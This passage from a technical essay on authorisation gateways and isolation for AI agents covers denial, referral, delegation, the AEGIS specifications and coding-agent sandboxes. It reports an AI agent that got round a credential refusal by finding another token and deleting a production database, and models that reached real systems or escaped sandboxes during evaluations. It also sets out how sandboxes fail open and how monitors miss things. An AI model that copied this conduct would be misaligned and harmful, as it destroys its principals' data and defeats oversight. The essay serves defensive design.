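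Tallam's design is looser about how a wait ends. Of its several ways to suspend an agent, Defer and Pause are relevant here. Defer saves the agent's state and waits for a condition. If the condition becomes true before the deadline, the agent continues from that state. If the deadline passes first, the system evaluates the action again and often switches to Pause or to a referral. Pause also waits for a condition, but it can have a time limit after which the agent resumes even if the condition is still false.

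Suppose the checkout deployment is waiting for a security check on a server. The deadline passes, Defer becomes Pause, Pause reaches its time limit, and the agent resumes even though nobody has finished the check. Tallam's general rule that an action does not proceed if a control it depends on fails might still stop the deployment, but a designer who copied only the definition of Pause would have a system that fails open after a delay. Neither definition requires the system to repeat the checks that passed before the wait.

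Tallam also treats denial as a special case of waiting, which makes a system that can only allow or deny equivalent to one that can only allow or pause indefinitely. The two look the same to someone who only observes whether the action runs. But a paused request, unlike a denied one, still has a saved state and a token for resuming it, so a mistake or a later change could restart it.

### When holding is as safe as denying

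Let C(t) be true if every precondition of the deployment holds at time t. After a denial, the deployment runs at time t only under this condition:

new request at t ∧ C(t)

After a hold, it runs only under this one:

wake-up at t ∧ C(t)

The formulas use the same C(t) only if the system checks a waking request as strictly as a new one. That requires the following:

- The request gives the agent no permission and reserves no resources while it waits.
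- On waking, the system repeats every check on exactly the same action, using current facts and current policy. An old approval counts only if a new request could also rely on it.
- The gap between the final check and the action is no longer than it would be for a new request.
- The wait has a deadline, and the request is never granted merely because the deadline has passed.

Under these conditions, any deployment that the gateway allows after a hold would also have passed as a new request at the same moment, so the hold is as safe as a denial followed by that new request.

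After a denial, though, the developer may never make a new request. Suppose the developer abandons the checkout fix at three because a colleague has found a better one, and forgets about the request on hold. At four the audit channel recovers, every precondition is met, and the gateway installs the abandoned fix. If the request had been denied, the fix would not have been installed, because nobody would have asked again. A hold can offer the same protection if the developer has to confirm the request before the final check, but then it saves little more than the effort of filling in the request again.

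This advantage of denial depends on a person deciding whether to ask again. If an agent resubmits its request every minute until it is approved, it has in effect created its own hold, with no deadline and no record of what it is waiting for. A company that chooses denial for this reason should also limit retries.

Denial is also simpler. Saltzer and Schroeder listed "economy of mechanism" as a principle because simple designs are easier to get right. A gateway that denies a request can log the reason and discard the request. One that holds the request has to store it, watch for the event that lets it resume, enforce a deadline and repeat the checks when the wait ends. Tallam's design also saves the agent's state, which takes more resources as the agent's context grows. Any of this code could contain a fault that lets a request through. Simplicity is probably the best general argument for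 denial, although it is weaker for a company that already runs a reliable queue.

None of the three papers compares denial with deferral on the same requests. Fernandez offers proofs. Wang and colleagues describe their travel and factory cases as constructed designs, not empirical validation. Tallam measured a reference implementation of the decision-making component, which took a few microseconds per decision, but left testing the full system with live agents for later. The AEGIS articles that require denial contain no measurements.

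Wang and colleagues describe an experiment that could be adapted to compare denial with holding. The agent, the tasks and the hidden disturbances stay the same while one safeguard is switched on or off, and the result that would count against the safeguard is specified in advance. The comparison would need to count unauthorised actions, requests that took effect after nobody wanted them, and the time that developers and reviewers lost.

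### Denial that tells the requester what is missing

A denial can close a request and still help the requester make a better one. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a user's accounts and data, has a procedure for this called step-up authentication. The software holds an access token, a credential that shows what it may do. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, describe the procedure:

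1. The software sends a request with its token.
2. The server decides that the user's login was too weak or too long ago. It denies the request and states what kind of login it requires.
3. The software sends the user to an authorisation server to log in again.
4. The authorisation server issues a new token.
5. The software repeats the request with the new token.
6. The server checks the new token and grants the request.

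The server can specify which login methods it accepts and set a maximum age for the login, which is five seconds in one example. This is denial in the strict sense, because the second attempt is a new request with a new check. The server doesn't keep the first request open, so the software must keep its own record of the task. If the user cannot log in as required, the authorisation server should return an error rather than a weaker token. Otherwise the software could repeatedly obtain tokens that the server will never accept.

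The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data, has a similar procedure. Under the 28 July revision of the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server should refuse a request if the token lacks a necessary "scope", a named permission such as "files:write". The refusal should list all the scopes the operation needs, so that the user does not have to approve them one by one. The agent's software can then ask for a new token and retry, but only a few times before it treats the refusal as permanent.

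Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and many of its step-up rules are recommendations. The protocol does not list Bertocci and Campbell's standard among those it builds on, so its step-up covers scopes but not how recently the user logged in.

Its step-up also tends to accumulate authority. The software requests the new scopes along with all the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. If the coding agent obtains a scope for deploying the checkout fix, it will request it again the next time it steps up for something else. This works against least privilege. Bertocci and Campbell point out that it may be better for software to keep both old and new tokens and choose the right one for each request.

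A new token also cannot fix a broken audit channel. The agent needs to know that the fault is on the gateway's side and whether retrying could help. AEGIS Initiative marks each error as retryable or not, so an agent may retry after a failure to write the audit record, but not after asking for a capability it does not have. For OAuth, Lombardo (2025) and others proposed an "insufficient_authorization" error that would let a server state requirements from its own policies. Their draft was due to expire on 1 January 2026.

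The explanation also has to reach someone who can act on it. A typical deployment of the protocol may involve a user, a host program and one or more clients (Tabata, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026), so a message can get lost in several places. In February 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported such a case in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*. The editor did not show the missing scopes or offer a way to approve them, and the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. This is one person's report about one version of the software, but it illustrates how a helpful denial can still leave the user stuck.

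Detailed refusals can help attackers too. Bertocci and Campbell warn that if a server demands a stronger login from only some users, an attacker may work out which accounts have high privileges and target them with phishing. A compromised agent could similarly use a detailed refusal to learn which check to attack. The gateway could give the agent a short error code and keep the details in the log that AEGIS Initiative already requires for operators.

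### Where AEGIS allows referral

The AEGIS Initiative applies its ban on referral inconsistently. Its constitution's deny-by-default article requires denial whenever governance "cannot complete its evaluation", but *AEGIS Governance Engine Specification* (Tannenbaum, 2026) sets different outcomes for different faults.

| Fault | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The request lacks a required field | DENY |
| The policy engine is unavailable | ESCALATE (referral) |
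| The risk engine is unavailable | ESCALATE (referral) |
| The audit system is unavailable | DENY, unless a buffer for audit records is working |
| The set of policies is corrupt | DENY for everything except emergency capabilities |

If the policy engine is down, a gateway cannot finish evaluating a request. The constitution's article requires the gateway to deny the request in that case, but the engine specification has the gateway refer it to a person or a higher authority. The specification does not have the gateway refer requests when the policies are corrupt, although the gateway cannot apply the policies in either case.

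The dates may explain part of the conflict, because Tannenbaum last updated the specification on 6 March 2026, nine days before the version of the constitution that added the article on deny-by-default. But the constitution is also internally inconsistent, because AEGIS's *Article III — Deterministic Enforcement* allows either denial or referral when part of the governance system fails.

A narrower reading of the ban removes some of the conflict, because a working policy engine is not one of the four preconditions in the article on deny-by-default. The risk engine's score, from 0 to 100, is separate from the six threat levels, so the gateway might still be able to classify a request without the risk engine. On this reading, neither fault is an unmet precondition, so referral does not break the ban, but it still conflicts with the broader demand for denial whenever the evaluation is incomplete.

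The AEGIS documents also differ on what happens to a request after referral. Under the engine specification, the request stays open until someone allows or denies it. In RFC-0002, which AEGIS Initiative froze on 26 March, "Escalated" is a final state, so if someone then approved the action, it would presumably need a new request.

Suppose the online shop's policy forbids deployments on the day of a big sale, and the policy engine is down that day. The gateway refers the checkout deployment to the release manager, who doesn't know about the policy and approves it. The engine specification gives an explicit prohibition precedence over a permission but does not require the gateway to check for prohibitions after a referral, so the deployment could go ahead. Under the rules of Wang and colleagues, the manager's approval would trigger a new check, and the deployment could not run until the policy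 engine was back and able to apply the prohibition. Denial would also have stopped the deployment, since a new request would have to pass the same policy.

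## The authority check

Sufficient authority is one of the conditions the rule requires, but the gateway must confirm several facts to establish it. The release manager must be entitled to approve the checkout deployment, the request must come from the shop's own coding agent, and someone with authority over the checkout page must have let the agent act for them.

### What the gateway has to establish

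For the checkout deployment, there are four questions:

1. Which agent is asking?
2. Whose authority is it using?
3. Is the delegation still valid, and does it cover this action?
4. May the approver approve work at this level?

Systems usually settle the first question with a credential, such as a signed certificate or a token. Some tokens work for anyone who presents them, so they prove that the sender has the token but not that the company meant the sender to have it.

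The second and third questions are about delegation, which means letting someone else use part of one's own authority. AEGIS Initiative requires every delegation to be explicit, limited in scope and time, and logged. The developer might let the agent work on the checkout page until Friday, with no access to customer data. If the agent then hands the testing to a second agent, the second agent should get no more authority than the first one has. For a chain of n delegations, the last agent's authority is at most:

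A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Here A₁ is the set of actions the first delegation allows, A₂ is the set the second allows, and so on, and ∩ keeps only the actions that every delegation allows. The chain also ends as soon as any of its deadlines passes or anyone in it withdraws their delegation.

For the fourth question, AEGIS has four authority levels, L0 to L3, which are separate from its six threat levels. An operator has L1, a system administrator L2 and a governance auditor L3. Nobody may authorise an action above their own level. Whoever acts also needs a grant for that specific action on that specific resource, so an administrator without a grant for the deployment service cannot deploy.

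Escalation complicates this because the agent is asking for more authority than the developer gave it, and possibly more than the developer has. The extra authority has to come from the approver, so her authority sets the limit. If the gateway checked only the developer's delegation, it would refuse every escalation. But it still has to check the delegation, because otherwise an agent that nobody had assigned to the checkout page could use her approval.

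### Insufficient and unverifiable authority

Authority is insufficient if the gateway has the facts and they do not meet the requirement, and unverifiable if the gateway cannot establish the facts. In three-valued logic, these results are false and unknown, respectively.

| What the gateway finds | Authority is | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager may approve Level 3 work, and the request is Level 4 | Insufficient | Approval from people entitled to approve Level 4 |
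| The developer's delegation excludes deployments | Insufficient | A wider delegation, if the developer may give one |
| The identity server does not respond | Unverifiable | An operator restores the server |
| The signature on the delegation does not match | Unverifiable | An operator finds out whether someone forged the delegation or a fault damaged it |

AEGIS denies the request in all four cases, but confusing insufficient with unverifiable authority can do lasting damage. Suppose the identity server is down, and a hurried developer takes the refusal to mean that the agent lacks permission. He gives the agent a more powerful credential that does not depend on the server. The server recovers within the hour, but the agent keeps the credential. The opposite mistake is less harmful, since an operator merely wastes an afternoon looking for a fault in a working gateway. Even a short error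 code should therefore distinguish insufficient from unverifiable authority.

### Two approvers at the highest level

AEGIS Initiative requires two independent approvers at Level 5, and no configuration can reduce that to one, however senior that person is. The stated reason is that errors at this level are the hardest to reverse, so the control should not depend on one person's judgment. The wording for Level 4 is looser. One passage requires "dual-control approval" and another requires "dual oversight", which could mean that one person approves while another watches.

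A second approver helps in two ways. A thief who steals one manager's credential still cannot get the request through, and a mistake by one approver can be caught by the other only if their mistakes do not coincide. Suppose each approver wrongly approves a bad request with probability p, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ. The probability that both approve it is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two approvers each have a 5 per cent chance of approving a bad request, and their errors are uncorrelated, both will approve it 0.25 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises roughly tenfold, to about 2.6 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why independence matters. Two managers who both rely on the agent's own summary of its request may make the same mistake, and so may a manager and an assistant who follows her lead.

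A gateway can require approval from two different people, not just two accounts, and refuse to count the person who made the request. It can also check that both approvers saw and approved the same version of the request. It is much harder to establish whether the second approver thought about the request for herself.

### An authorisation function for tool calls

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a version of the authority check that runs before each tool call. It has this form:

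authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its name, parameters and context. P is the agent's "passport", a signed credential that states its identity, capabilities and limits. Π is the set of policy rules for that kind of action. The function returns a decision D, which is ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE (referral), and a signed log entry L. It works through these checks in order:

1. If the passport is not active, for example because someone has suspended it, the decision is DENY.
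2. If the passport does not list the capability that the call needs, the decision is DENY.
3. If no policy for that capability is available, the decision is DENY.
4. If nobody has verified the agent's identity as thoroughly as the policy requires, the decision is DENY. The levels of verification run from the agent's own claim, through a confirmed email address, to government identity documents and financial records.
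5. If any rule forbids the call, for example because a payment exceeds the agent's limit, the decision is DENY.
6. If the passport requires human approval, the decision is ESCALATE.
7. Otherwise, the decision is ALLOW.

Because referral comes after every ground for denial, a reviewer sees only requests that have passed all the other checks. The AEGIS Initiative's ban on referring a request with an unmet precondition has the same effect. Uchibeke's software does not yet produce the ESCALATE decision, and companies that want human approval have to build that step themselves.

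The rules in step 5 have the form "deny if", which is risky when data are missing. Uchibeke therefore has each policy list the fields it needs. If a refund request has no amount, the software cannot test whether the amount is too high, so it denies the request.

The function covers the agent's identity and scope well, but the other questions less fully. Version 1.0 has no model of delegation from one agent to another, and the function has no separate input for the approver's authority. It also checks each call separately, so an agent with a limit of $5,000 per payment could exceed a total limit by making many smaller payments. Uchibeke acknowledges this problem and plans to fix it. The guarantee that nothing runs without an ALLOW holds only if the surrounding software calls the function every time.

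Uchibeke tested the design with a public game in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. By March 2026, the game had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorisation decisions. The easiest and hardest tiers used the same model and interface but different policies.

| | Easiest tier | Hardest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Permissive, with high limits | Restrictive |
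| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy software | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6 per cent) | 0 |

In the easiest tier, the model refused to request a transfer in 202 attempts. The policy software allowed 581 of the remaining 586, and the other seven successes happened before it was fully in place. In the hardest tier, the software denied every request it received, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

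The significance of the zero depends on the hardest tier's policy, which Uchibeke describes in two ways. In one passage, the agent has no capabilities and a limit of $0. Under that policy, a transfer was possible only if a player got around the software, so the result shows only that the software refused what it was set to refuse. In another passage, the policy permits transfers to approved recipients within set limits, which would be a harder test. Uchibeke does not report how often a policy this strict would block legitimate transfers. Players also chose which tier to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software and runs the game.

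In the easiest tier, players persuaded the model in about three-quarters of their attempts, so the model's own judgment was a poor authority check.

### Agents that may not start an approval

In AEGIS, an agent may request an escalation but may not approve its own request. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a stricter system for agents that help run a large cloud provider's network. There, a single change to production that needs approval from several people must be started by someone or something other than an AI agent.

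Each agent operates under what Malik and colleagues call a compound identity. It combines a token from the person the agent is working for, the agent's own identity, and the context of the task, such as the incident it is investigating. What the agent may do is the intersection:

person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ limits of the task

The agent can therefore never do more than the person could, and it can usually do much less. Agents may read data about the core platform and network devices but may not change them. If an agent finds a fault that needs a configuration change, it passes the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written and reviewed in advance. A playbook may have write permissions that the agent lacks, but for at most eight hours at a time.

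Malik and colleagues bar agents from starting multi-party approvals on the grounds that an unpredictable program should never authorise its own high-risk operations. But a program that asks two people for approval has not authorised anything, so this reason justifies only a narrower rule. A better reason may be that an agent could flood the approvers with requests or word a bad request persuasively. At the online shop, the developer would have to read the agent's fix and submit the deployment himself, so he would have to want the change before anyone else considered it. The drawback is that the fix would wait until he submitted it.

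The exclusion also leaves another route open, because a misled agent could choose the wrong playbook, or the right one for the wrong device, and the playbook would make a change that the agent could not make directly. Reviewing the steps in advance limits what can go wrong, but it cannot establish whether they should be run at a particular time.

Malik and colleagues report on eight months of use with more than 20 agents, which carried out about 450 operations a day. They found no unauthorised writes. The system detected 47 attempts to gain more privilege and blocked them all, and it wrongly denied 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations. If that rate applies to the daily operations, the system wrongly denies one or two a day. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they imagined capabilities they lacked, so refusing by default was useful even without an attacker.

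These figures describe the whole system. Malik and colleagues did not measure what the ban on starting approvals contributed, and they had no comparison period without it. The 47 attempts are only those that were detected, and a harmful write that the policy permitted would not count as unauthorised. The engineers who built the system also reported its results.

The design requires the person behind the agent to have an active session, so an agent that responds to an incident at night may have no one whose authority it can use.

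### Authority that lapses after it was granted

Someone may withdraw authority between the approval and the action. AEGIS Initiative makes revocation immediate and invalidates any work in progress under the revoked authority. This rule is clear when a deployment has not started. If the agent has already installed the new checkout code on five of ten servers, an immediate stop leaves customers with two versions of the page. The shop needs to decide in advance whether the agent should stop there or restore the old code, and who authorizes the repair.

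Authority can also stop being justified without anyone revoking it. Suppose the shop let its agent make small changes without review because the agent had done well in tests, and then switched the agent to a different model. The test results are still genuine, but they came from the old model, so they no longer justify skipping review.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a system around this distinction. A piece of evidence e supports an agent's authority at time t only under this condition:

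Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and has not expired, and applicable if the conditions under which it was collected still hold. The system works out the agent's current authority from the company's policy and the evidence that passes both tests. This authority can never exceed the ceiling set by the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

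Every time the agent's authority changes, the system adds one to a counter called the authority epoch. Each approval carries the epoch in which the system issued it. If an order gets approval in epoch 41 and reaches the front of a queue in epoch 42, the enforcement point rejects it, and the agent needs a new authorisation. The counter goes up whether authority has grown or shrunk, so an old approval fails even if the new rules would allow the action.

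Shajari tested this in a stock-trading prototype. In one scenario, the agent stayed the same, but the market moved into conditions in which the agent had not been evaluated. The agent's limit fell from $10,000 an order to $1,000, and it lost the authority to trade live by itself. The agent regained both when the market returned to normal. In another scenario, two policies received the same evidence. The cautious one cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders up to $5,000. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect authority, as intended.

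The test of an out-of-date approval used an order authorised in epoch 1. After a change moved the system to epoch 2, the gateway rejected the order, and the simulated broker received no calls. The test sent the order directly to the gateway, without a real queue. With a real broker, authority could still change between the gateway's check and the broker's acceptance of the order, which is the gap Fernandez described between deciding and acting.

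Several other features exist only in Shajari's model. The prototype does not enforce limits on delegation, reduce an agent's authority because of its behaviour, or increase that authority step by step as good evidence accumulates. Shajari also did not test enforcement across several systems. Shajari designed the software and ran the scenarios, which tested it against its own specification in one field.

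The epoch also cannot reflect a change nobody has noticed. If a thief takes a credential at noon and the shop finds out at three, the counter doesn't change during those three hours, and the thief's requests carry a current epoch. Continuous authorisation shortens the time between learning that authority has lapsed and acting on it, but not the time it takes to learn.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a private area for testing. The agent then searched unrelated files, found a more powerful token, and used it to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it. In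 *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Some details of the story come from the agent's own explanation of what it did, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about them. But Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, confirms the central facts that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that Railway's systems treated the agent like any other authenticated caller.

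Railway's authority check worked by its own standard, because the token was valid and its permissions covered deletion. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletion, so it had delegated more authority than it meant to. Railway also did not check whether the sender was the program meant to have the token, or whether the sender's task was related to production.

The mismatch in the staging environment did stop the agent from doing whatever it first tried to do. To see why this achieved so little, let c₁ to cₖ be the credentials within the agent's reach. If each works for anyone who presents it, the agent can do anything in this set:

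permissions(c₁) ∪ permissions(c₂) ∪ … ∪ permissions(cₖ)

The union (∪) includes every action that at least one credential allows, so refusing one credential prevents an action only if no other credential allows it. The PocketOS agent had the ability to delete both before and after the mismatch. The refusal may have prompted the agent to search for another token, although it could have come across that token during some other task.

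Closing the request would have been no better than holding it, because in either case the agent was free to look for another way. A stricter response would be to pause the whole task after a refused credential and alert a person. That would probably have helped here, but it would also interrupt work whenever someone mistypes a password in a settings file.

Malik and colleagues' compound identity addresses the problem more directly by replacing the union with an intersection. If the task is limited to staging, a token with access to production does not extend the agent's access beyond staging. This works only if the system that holds the data requires the full identity and no longer accepts the token alone. A check inside the coding tool, such as Uchibeke's, could also have intercepted the command, but only with a rule that identified it as a deletion of production data.

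The online shop could have the same weakness. If a developer saved a copy of the deployment service's credentials in a folder the agent can read, the agent can use them to deploy even after the gateway correctly refuses the checkout deployment.

Railway recovered the data and changed its systems so that a deletion ordered by a program can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions people ordered through its website already could be. The authority check is unchanged, so an agent with a similar token could still order the deletion, but the owner could reverse it within 48 hours.

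## The isolation check

The PocketOS agent could do harm with the token it found only because it could also connect to Railway's systems. Isolation limits what an agent can reach once its permissions allow it to act. AEGIS's preconditions for escalation include feasible isolation, and at Level 5 the isolation must be in place before any work starts.

### What isolation limits

A common form of isolation is a sandbox on an ordinary computer. The operating system might let the coding agent change files in only one folder. The agent still shares the operating system with other programs, so a flaw in that system could let the agent out of the sandbox. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer in software, gives the agent its own operating system. *Choose a sandbox environment*, Anthropic's guide for users of its coding agent, Claude Code, covers options from a light sandbox around each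 command to a separate virtual machine.

Network isolation limits which machines the agent can contact. Companies can build it from firewall rules and segmentation, which divides a network into parts with few connections between them. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, an analyst at the research firm Gartner recommends this approach and checking for open ports that lead outside.

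Physical separation is the strongest form of isolation. An air-gapped computer has no network connection, so data can leave only if someone carries it out. The agent can still damage anything on the computer.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. If the network is open and the shop's agent can read a password file, it can send the password anywhere. If the network is closed but the agent can change any file, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

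Few agents are completely isolated, because the language model usually runs on its provider's servers and the agent needs a connection to them. So "isolated" usually means that the agent has only a short list of connections.

A sandbox may also cover only part of an agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and to the programs they start. Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules. If the shop blocks a website for shell commands, the web tool may still load it. For one boundary around everything, Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container or a virtual machine.

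### What AEGIS requires at Level 5

AEGIS Initiative's *Protocol 7 — Isolation Protocol* sets six requirements for work at Level 5. Apart from the approval of two people, they are:

- Someone confirms that physical or network isolation is in effect.
- A human operator is present, in person or remotely, for as long as the work lasts.
- The system records the state of its governance just before isolation begins.
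- The audit channel works from inside the isolated environment.
- A written rollback plan states when the work must stop and how the system returns to its earlier state.

The isolation bounds the damage if the gateway's own limits fail. The operator is there to stop work that goes wrong, which is realistic for a job that takes an hour. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an operator who was only watching would probably have been too late.

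AEGIS Initiative calls for checking the audit channel after isolation is established, which makes sense because cutting the network may also cut the channel. To keep the audit records, the company must either leave a path open for them, which is an exception to the isolation, or store them inside the environment.

The protocol has no separate rule that work must stop if isolation fails partway through. But the rollback plan must name the conditions for a halt, and a company would be wise to list loss of isolation first. The company would also need a way to detect that loss.

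If isolation is infeasible, AEGIS denies the request rather than accepting weaker isolation. AEGIS Initiative calls this "a binary requirement". The strictness is easy to defend because people who want the work done are likely to regard whatever isolation they already have as good enough. But network isolation comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no check needs a definition of what counts as isolated. A list of permitted connections would provide one, and the check would fail if any other connection were open.

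AEGIS Initiative's *Protocol 3 — Threat Escalation Protocol* does not specify how much isolation each level below Level 5 needs, so the online shop would have to decide what a checkout deployment at Level 3 requires.

### Configured, tested and current isolation

A gateway may "confirm" isolation because the settings call for it, because someone has tried to make forbidden connections and failed, or because no forbidden connection is open when the agent acts. Only the third condition means the agent is contained, and the first two are evidence for it.

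Suppose the shop runs the checkout deployment in the sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The job should reach only the deployment service, so a developer writes a list of allowed addresses containing just that service. The gateway reads the list, finds one address and marks the isolation check as passed.

In Codex, however, that list has no effect unless the network proxy feature is on, and the proxy is off by default. If the developer has given commands network access and left the proxy off, those commands have "unrestricted direct outbound access", according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The job could then contact the customer database or any server on the internet, even though the list the gateway read is correct.

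Reading more settings would fix this case, but some settings are easy to overlook. *Claude Code Sandbox*, by the software firm makandra, describes a setup that enables the sandbox but leaves every Unix socket open. The firm's tests need these sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. The firm accepts the risk because the agent would otherwise have to run without a sandbox more often. That may be reasonable on a developer's laptop, but Anthropic warns that if one of the sockets belongs to Docker, a program that manages containers, access to it effectively gives access to the whole computer. A gateway that checked only whether the sandbox was enabled would pass this setup.

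A test gives better evidence, but its limits are easy to state. Let F(t) be the set of forbidden connections that are open at time t. Isolation holds at that moment if:

F(t) = ∅

A test at an earlier time t₀ tries some set T of forbidden connections. If they all fail, the test has established only this:

F(t₀) ∩ T = ∅

The isolation check doesn't cover connections that nobody tried or changes made after t₀. Failed connection attempts therefore can't fully prove isolation, however many there are, though a single successful connection disproves it.

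A connection can also fail for reasons other than isolation. The shop's gateway could test isolation by having the deployment job try to contact an outside test server, which should fail. But the attempt would also fail if the server were down, so the gateway should confirm from outside the sandbox that the server responds. It should also confirm that the job can reach the deployment service. Otherwise the gateway could mistake a general network fault for isolation, and the forbidden connections might work once the network recovers.

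The test has to run where the agent's commands run. In Claude Code, a command that a person types at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the test commands. Codex includes a command that runs any other command inside its sandbox.

To keep the isolation result current, the shop can repeat the test just before the deployment and monitor connections during it. It can also choose a design that blocks connections when it fails. On Linux, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each address. If that proxy crashes, the command loses its connection. By contrast, if the shop relies on a filter on an otherwise open connection, a crash could let traffic through unchecked.

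### When a coding agent's sandbox cannot start

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but it cannot start, because a required program is missing or the operating system is unsupported, the sandbox fails open and Claude Code runs commands without it. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, the user sees a warning when this happens. A developer who misses the warning may not realize that the isolation they configured is not in place.

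A command may also fail because the sandbox blocks something it needs. Claude may then ask to run it again outside the sandbox, which is an escalation. One permission mode prompts the user, another denies the request, and the most permissive lets the command run without a prompt. A user's standing rule that allows the command also approves the second attempt without a prompt, so a developer who meant to let the agent run tests in its sandbox may also have let it run them outside.

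Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default mode. On Linux, it uses the program bubblewrap, or a bundled helper if bubblewrap is missing. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing or the helper cannot work, but does not specify whether commands still run after the helper fails. Bubblewrap cannot work on WSL1, an old system for running Linux programs on Windows, and commands that needed it there failed with an obscure error. In April, OpenAI (2026) made Codex refuse these commands earlier, with a clear message. This is good evidence that Codex fails closed on one unsupported platform, but other faults might have other results.

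Both products have settings that make the sandbox harder to avoid.

| Product | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `failIfUnavailable` set to true | The program exits at startup if the sandbox cannot start |
| Claude Code | `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to false | Claude cannot rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code | `strictAllowlist` set to true | The sandbox refuses connections to unlisted hosts without asking the user |
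| Codex | `allowed_sandbox_modes` | Administrators can rule out running without a sandbox |
| Codex | `allowed_permission_profiles` | Codex denies every permission profile missing from the list |

Of these, only `failIfUnavailable` turns a failed start into a refusal. The two Codex settings control what a developer may choose, but not what happens when the chosen sandbox breaks. *Codex CLI Network Security* (Vaughan, 2026) says that if a developer picks a forbidden value, Codex switches to the nearest permitted one and notifies the developer. The stricter list of profiles, described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, also excludes any profile that a future version might add.

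A company that requires sandboxing in Claude Code needs both of the first two settings, and should set them centrally so that developers cannot change them. Even then, commands on a separate exclusion list run outside the sandbox. The sandbox does not work directly on Windows, so Claude Code will not start there with `failIfUnavailable` on.

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer David Wiesen recalls that when Codex had no Windows sandbox, users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. He says neither option was good.

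When Codex's sandbox cannot work inside a Docker container, OpenAI instead advises the user to configure the container to provide the isolation, then run Codex inside it with full access. This is sound if the container is isolated, but if it isn't, Codex's own restrictions no longer help. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

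### Evaluations with an open network

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in environments that should be cut off from the internet, some of which were built by a partner, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, some machines had internet access, and neither company knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that, in three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems while attempting their exercises.

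Anthropic discovered this by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported an escape by its own models. The three incidents involved six of those runs. The search missed some transcripts from environments that also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. The same kind of mistake therefore went unnoticed for about six months, during which the lack of any alarm was no evidence that the environments were closed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate, but so far this account comes only from Anthropic.

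Anthropic had assumed its evaluation environments were isolated because they were supposed to be. OpenAI's models, by contrast, got out of a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw. A simple connection test before each run would probably have exposed the open network in Anthropic's evaluations, but OpenAI's environment would probably have passed it.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to do the following, and says it follows the same practices itself:

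- Before every evaluation, they verify that the environment has no outside connection except to the model being tested.
- Before a series of runs, they have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- During each run, a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise watches the model's actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond those limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

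If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. The company also recommends instructing a model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. That instruction stays correct even if someone has misconfigured the network.

The first two practices would catch an open network and some sandbox flaws. The monitor is meant to catch what they miss, but it may miss things too. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but a separate set of monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, would have missed one incident. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

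### Work on production systems

Requiring isolation seems open to a serious objection, since an agent cut off from the production servers cannot install new checkout code on them. The objection is stronger against the AEGIS protocol, which denies a Level 5 escalation if the environment cannot be isolated from production systems. Read literally, this rules out all Level 5 work on production, even though the AEGIS Initiative expects Level 5 work to involve important infrastructure.

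The protocol also describes the purpose of isolation as keeping the work from affecting anything outside its declared scope. On this reading, the shop could put its ten checkout servers in scope and keep the customer database out. The agent would be isolated from most of production, but the shop would still need to limit the damage it could do to the checkout servers.

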